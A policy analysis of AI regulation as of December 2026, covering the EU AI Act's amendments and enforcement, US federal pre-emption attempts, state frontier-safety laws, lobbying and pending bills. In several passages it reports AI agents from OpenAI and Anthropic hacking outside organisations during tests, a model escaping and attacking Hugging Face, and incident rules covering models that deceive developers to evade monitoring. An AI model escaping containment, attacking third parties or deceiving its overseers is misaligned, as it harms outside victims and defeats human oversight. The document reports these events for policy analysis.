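The new dates will have a permanent effect because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on sale when the duties begin. These systems have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. For example, a company that launches a program for screening tenants' credit in June 2027 would have had to meet the high-risk duties from the first sale under the old timetable. Now it can keep selling the same design after December 2027 without meeting them. Many AI products change too often to stay exempt for long, but the rule gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid major redesigns.

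The Omnibus also loosened some duties. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now need only take measures to help those staff learn about it. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. Machinery moves out of the Act's main high-risk rules, although the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law by August 2028.

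The Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, in 2025, saying it foresaw no agreement on it. The directive, which the Commission had proposed in 2022, would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. That would have helped a rejected job applicant who suspects discrimination but can't see how the software works.

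A revised product liability law, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, fills part of the gap. It covers software and lets people claim for injury or damaged property without proving fault, but it doesn't cover discrimination. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who had led the Parliament's work on the directive, complained in autumn 2026 that the EU had neglected AI liability. Uuk reports that other members have proposed adding liability provisions to the Act.

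### The Commission's new powers

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order a developer to fix a problem and have a model taken off the European market. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

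The maximum fine of 3 per cent would be about $392 million on OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion, nearly 400 times California's limit for a single violation. Even that might not deter a company in a close race. In the Alder and Birch example, a company that cut its tests while its rival did not would have sales of $17 billion. Its maximum fine would be $510 million, about an eighth of the $4 billion it gained by cutting them. Losing access to European customers would hurt much more, so the power to restrict a model matters more than the fine.

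The Omnibus gave the AI Office more powers over products such as chatbots when the same company makes both the product and the underlying model. The Office's officials can inspect business premises, copy records and question staff. But they can inspect only premises in the EU, and OpenAI and Anthropic do much of their research in California.

If a company under investigation over one of these products offers to change its behaviour, the AI Office can also make the offer legally binding and fine the company for breaking it. Trump's "morally binding" pact has no such mechanism.

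### Thirty-six people

The unit that enforces the model rules had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The New York Times later put the AI Office's safety unit at about 40. The AI Office can compel developers to cooperate, but it has far fewer people to examine their models than UK AISI has.

Those few people must evaluate models, check developers' risk assessments, and handle public complaints, whistleblower reports and objections from companies that build on other developers' models. The wider AI Office must also respond within four months when national authorities ask it to act against a product it supervises.

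AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks have asked the Commission to expand the Act's team of 36 officials to 160 by 2030. It predicts that enforcement with the current team will be selective and depend on complaints. Relying on complaints would be a serious weakness in overseeing internal tests, since the public can't complain about a model it has never seen. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, said the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

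The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but leaves the amount to the EU's usual budget negotiations. The office can hire outside experts. When it finds that a company has broken the product rules, it can also charge that company for the full cost of enforcement. Fines go into the EU's general budget, so they won't pay for more inspectors.

### Who signed the code of practice

The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last draws heavily on companies' own frontier safety frameworks. Developers who don't sign the code must still meet the duties.

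| Developer | Position when the Commission published its list in August 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral | Signed the whole code |
| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter |
| Meta | Refused |

Meta refused to sign the code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the law and show the Commission some other way that it does. Signatories get less certainty than a harmonised standard would give them, because following the code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance.

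The AI Office has used the code to limit the clauses that let developers relax their safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model. At a July 2026 meeting, the office told signatories that companies could invoke such clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with suitable evidence and procedures (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). A developer that relaxed its safeguards in response to a competitor would therefore have to justify the decision to a regulator. The office has yet to show what evidence it would accept.

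### OpenAI, Anthropic and the research exemption

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

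OpenAI and Anthropic received requests for information after their agents hacked outside organisations that summer. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

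The companies may have a good legal defence. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Some lawyers therefore argue that the Commission has no authority over the incidents. The exemption is sensible, because a university shouldn't need a compliance department to run an experiment. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but that rule concerns planned trials and would be hard to apply to an agent that escaped by accident.

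People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act's wording gives this argument some support. Developers of the most powerful models must assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use, and the word "development" would add very little if the law ignored everything before launch.

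The dispute is partly about whether the duty applies to each model separately or to the company's overall risk management. Suppose a developer sells model A in Europe and is still testing model B, which escapes and attacks a hospital. If the duty applies to each model separately, the Commission can't act over B until it goes on sale. But if the duty covers the company's risk management, B's escape is evidence that the precautions around A may be inadequate too. The Commission's case would be easier if the model that escaped was already on the market. Stan described one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship, which suggests that it may have been on the market already.

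The answer matters beyond these two cases because developers increasingly use unreleased models to write code and do research, sometimes for months before a launch. Under the broad reading of the exemption, the only regulator with a legal right to examine frontier models would have to wait until much of the danger had passed or the harm had occurred.

### A delay on one track and enforcement on the other

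*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) warns companies not to mistake the amendment for a broad pause. Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk AI, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time.

The claim that regulation is losing out to deployment speed is mostly right for high-risk systems. Postponing the rules is not itself deregulation, because the core duties survive. But weakening the training duty and widening the exemption for systems sold before the deadline are deregulation, and the withdrawal of the liability directive has left victims with fewer ways to challenge a decision. A job applicant rejected by biased software in 2027 can still rely on discrimination and data protection law, but not on the safeguards the EU had promised for 2026.

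The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have become stricter on schedule, despite fears about competitiveness. The bigger threat to these rules is weak enforcement, which could happen without Parliament amending the Act. It could result from having too few inspectors or from a court ruling that puts companies' internal testing beyond regulators' reach.

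## American AI law, federal and state

The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act. In 2023 the closest thing to one was an executive order, which the next president cancelled. The main binding safety rules for frontier developers now come from the states, above all California.

### The federal withdrawal

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to require companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, how they protected its weights and what their safety tests found. The order didn't let officials block a model. The Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly but never finished it, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

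The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, aimed to speed up AI by removing rules and building data centres. It recommended that agencies consider a state's AI laws when awarding some federal money. It also backed research on interpretability and control, but imposed no duties on developers. Nothing has replaced the reporting requirement that Trump revoked, and the testing scheme he ordered in June 2026 is voluntary.

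### Attempts to override the states

A president can't repeal a state law. Pre-emption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject, requires an act of Congress or a regulation authorized by one.

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House budget bill | Ten-year ban on enforcing most of them | Senate removed it, 99 votes to 1 |
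| December 2025 | Trump's executive order | Lawsuits and pressure through federal grants | California, New York and Illinois still have frontier AI laws |
| June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act | Three-year override of laws on AI development | Gave way to the FRONTIER Act |
| July 2026 | First FRONTIER Act | Narrower override with no end date | Revised without it |
| September 2026 | Senate draft | Override, in return for federal powers to block models | Not law |

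In his order, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on the list risked losing some broadband funding. Days later, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a frontier AI law, according to the National Law Review.

Supporters of pre-emption had to offer more in return with each proposal. The 2025 ban would have replaced state laws with nothing. By September 2026, the Senate negotiators' draft paired an override of state laws with a legal duty of care for AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The three main bills pending in December would all leave stronger state laws in force, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

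### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. It would have required developers to have safety protocols before training began, and created a state board to issue guidance and set auditing standards. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost and ignored the risks of how they were used.

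Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and its report became the basis for SB 53, which he signed in September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the sponsors' concessions to opponents. They dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made risk assessments of internal models confidential. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the amended bill.

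### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally.

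Before SB 53, safety frameworks, model reports and most incident reporting were voluntary. The law might have prevented some of the lapses of 2025, such as Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It requires developers to publish the report by the day of release, and calling a public launch "experimental" would probably not excuse a delay.

The law would have done less to hold Anthropic to its promise to pause, because a company may weaken its safety framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also lets each company decide which risks are acceptable and doesn't require outside tests.

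Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The term is defined narrowly, so a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without injuring anyone, so OpenAI could argue that it didn't have to report the attack. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to carry out the law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

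The whistleblower rules protect staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. These staff can report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. If a worker shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

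Outside evaluators aren't on that list, so these rules would protect a researcher who told the attorney general about a gap in a company's monitoring records, but not one who told METR. This matters for cases like the three dismissals at OpenAI, where the dispute was partly about what staff may tell METR.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties, and no fine appears to have become public in the law's first eleven months. In February 2026, the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework called for. OpenAI denied this. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state won't publish its first anonymised summary until 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell whether companies are reporting much.

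### New York, Illinois and Colorado

Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, because the original version would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments replaced a test based on computing power with California's $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

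| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m |
| Who oversees it | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | New office in the financial regulator, and attorney general |
| Whistleblowers | Own set of protections | General labour law |

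New York's new office can write detailed rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains, whereas California's law gave its agencies little power to do so. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, notes that large developers must file disclosure statements and contribute to the office's costs. New York could therefore tighten its requirements without passing another law, and would have staff whose job is to read the filings.

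Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

Colorado's 2024 law aims to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It resembles the EU's rules for high-risk systems. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and pressure to narrow it continued. Trump criticised it by name in his December order. As in Europe, rules for frontier models have advanced while rules on everyday discrimination have been delayed.

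### Lobbying and campaign money

Federal disclosures show the developers' lobbying growing quickly from a low base.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $0.26m | $1.76m | About $3m |
| Anthropic | $0.28m | $0.72m | About $3m |
| Meta | $19m | $24m | About $26m |

Meta's totals cover everything it lobbies on, including privacy and competition law, so they overstate its spending on AI lobbying. The figures also leave out lobbying in the states, which made most of the new rules.

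Much more money has gone into elections. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It wants one national framework in place of state rules, and its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored RAISE. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's own legislative proposals.

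Leading the Future's total was about six times Anthropic's gift and roughly twelve times CAISI's annual budget. Opponents of state rules have still gained little in Congress, where support for pre-emption shrank during 2026. They may have done better in the states. The bills that passed in California and New York were much weaker than their sponsors' original versions, though the weakening began before most of this money arrived.

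### The bills open in December 2026

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own AI legislation in September. Hawley also opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions.

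The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It sorted developers into tiers. Any company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to report on it and disclose incidents. A company with $50 million in revenue that had also spent $1 billion on AI development over three years had to publish a framework and undergo an annual independent audit, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, pointed out that the bill would have overridden state laws immediately, although a market for auditors would take years to develop. Trahan's revised version drops that override, but Obernolte hasn't formally joined it.

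| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Before a release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
| Can the government block a model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

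The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the three bills. It would make developers liable if their models take unintended actions against third parties, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. It would also let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models improve, and to maintain a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The bill is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, who said it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

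Most of the bill's measures would start 18 months after it passed, although the commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately. OpenAI released at least four models in the autumn of 2026. At that pace, many more would reach the public before the testing regime began.

Amodei's November outline overlaps with the SAFE AI Act. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. His main addition is a 60-to-90-day wait before a much stronger model can help build the next one. The outline is a chief executive's proposal, and no legislator has introduced it.

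Any of these bills that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats take control in the next Congress, which improves the odds for similar bills, but Trump could veto them.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. It would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend one, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

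The word "imminent" could matter a lot. If evaluators found that an unreleased model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, but nobody was known to be planning an attack, a court could easily decide that the risk was foreseeable but not imminent. The company could then launch the model. In June, Amodei had proposed a lower bar, under which the government could block models that outside testers judged to pose "unacceptable risks".

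Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, said the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. That is plausible, since the government had used export controls that summer to suspend two of Anthropic's models without going to court. Critics also objected to the plan for evaluators, who would need no licence and could take payment from the companies they assessed. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

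Requiring the government to win in court before a block takes effect protects the company more than the public. An official could instead impose the block and have a judge review it within days. There is still a good argument for involving a court. Amodei's June essay called for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", and Anthropic had by then been through a bitter dispute with the Pentagon.

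Anthropic initially defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", in a statement quoted in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Within days it told lawmakers that the pre-emption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The draft would have overridden state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. These rules make up much of SB 53 and RAISE, both of which Anthropic had supported. The promised rewrite covered the pre-emption wording, but critics had at least as much reason to object to the high bar for blocking a model.

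### Regulatory capture and China

Since 2025, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends rules to its own advantage. Axios reports that Sacks used the same term for Amodei's November plan. The worry is that compliance costs a small company about as much as a large one. A $5 million audit would cost OpenAI 0.04 per cent of its 2025 revenue, but it could put a start-up with $10 million in the bank out of business.

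The laws that have passed mostly avoid this problem. SB 53 doesn't apply to a company that has never trained a model with 10²⁶ operations, and its most expensive duties start at $500 million in revenue. A supporter of the July FRONTIER Act made the same case for tying that bill's duties to heavy spending on AI research, in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Sacks's argument is stronger against licensing, as in the MONITOR Act, because established companies would know the regulator's staff and could afford to wait for approval.

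People also move easily between government and AI companies. Three people who worked on *Trust but Verify* have since changed jobs, one to the California office that receives incident reports, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI. Such moves are hard to avoid in a field with so few experts, but they give companies an advantage in arguments over details.

Anthropic's leaked draft is probably the best evidence for Sacks's suspicion, since the company wrote rules that would have made its own models hard to stop. Safety advocates attacked the draft for much the same reason, but they want a stricter law, written by Congress rather than by companies, while Sacks wants fewer rules. Capture is a risk in any regulation, and that risk alone doesn't show which remedy is better.

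The other objection is that rules would help China. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and must wait 90 days before using each much stronger model to build the next. If Chinese developers progress at the same speed and don't wait, the lead is gone after two generations. This is a serious problem for any one-sided slowdown, and part of the reason Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone. The objection has little force against SB 53, because publishing a report on the day of a launch doesn't delay the launch. Some safety rules would protect the lead, because better security makes it harder for a foreign government to steal a model.

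Companies no longer oppose all federal rules, at least in public. OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the country needs "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", as quoted in Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026).

### Compared with 2023

| | End of 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law on frontier safety | None | None |
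| Duty to report test results to the federal government | Yes, by presidential order | None |
| Federal action to stop or delay a model | None | Twice in 2026 |
| State laws on frontier safety | None | California, New York and Illinois |

Federal rules are weaker than in 2023, but the federal government has interfered with model launches more than it did under Biden, using export controls and informal requests. This interference gives companies a reason to be careful, but the public can't check whether officials treated companies consistently or stopped the right models. A law like the MONITOR Act would replace this discretion with a procedure that companies could predict and challenge.

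State rules are stronger than in 2023, when there were none for frontier models. They are still modest, and the more careful developers were already doing much of what they require. Their main effect so far has been to stop other developers from opting out and to make it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own published framework.
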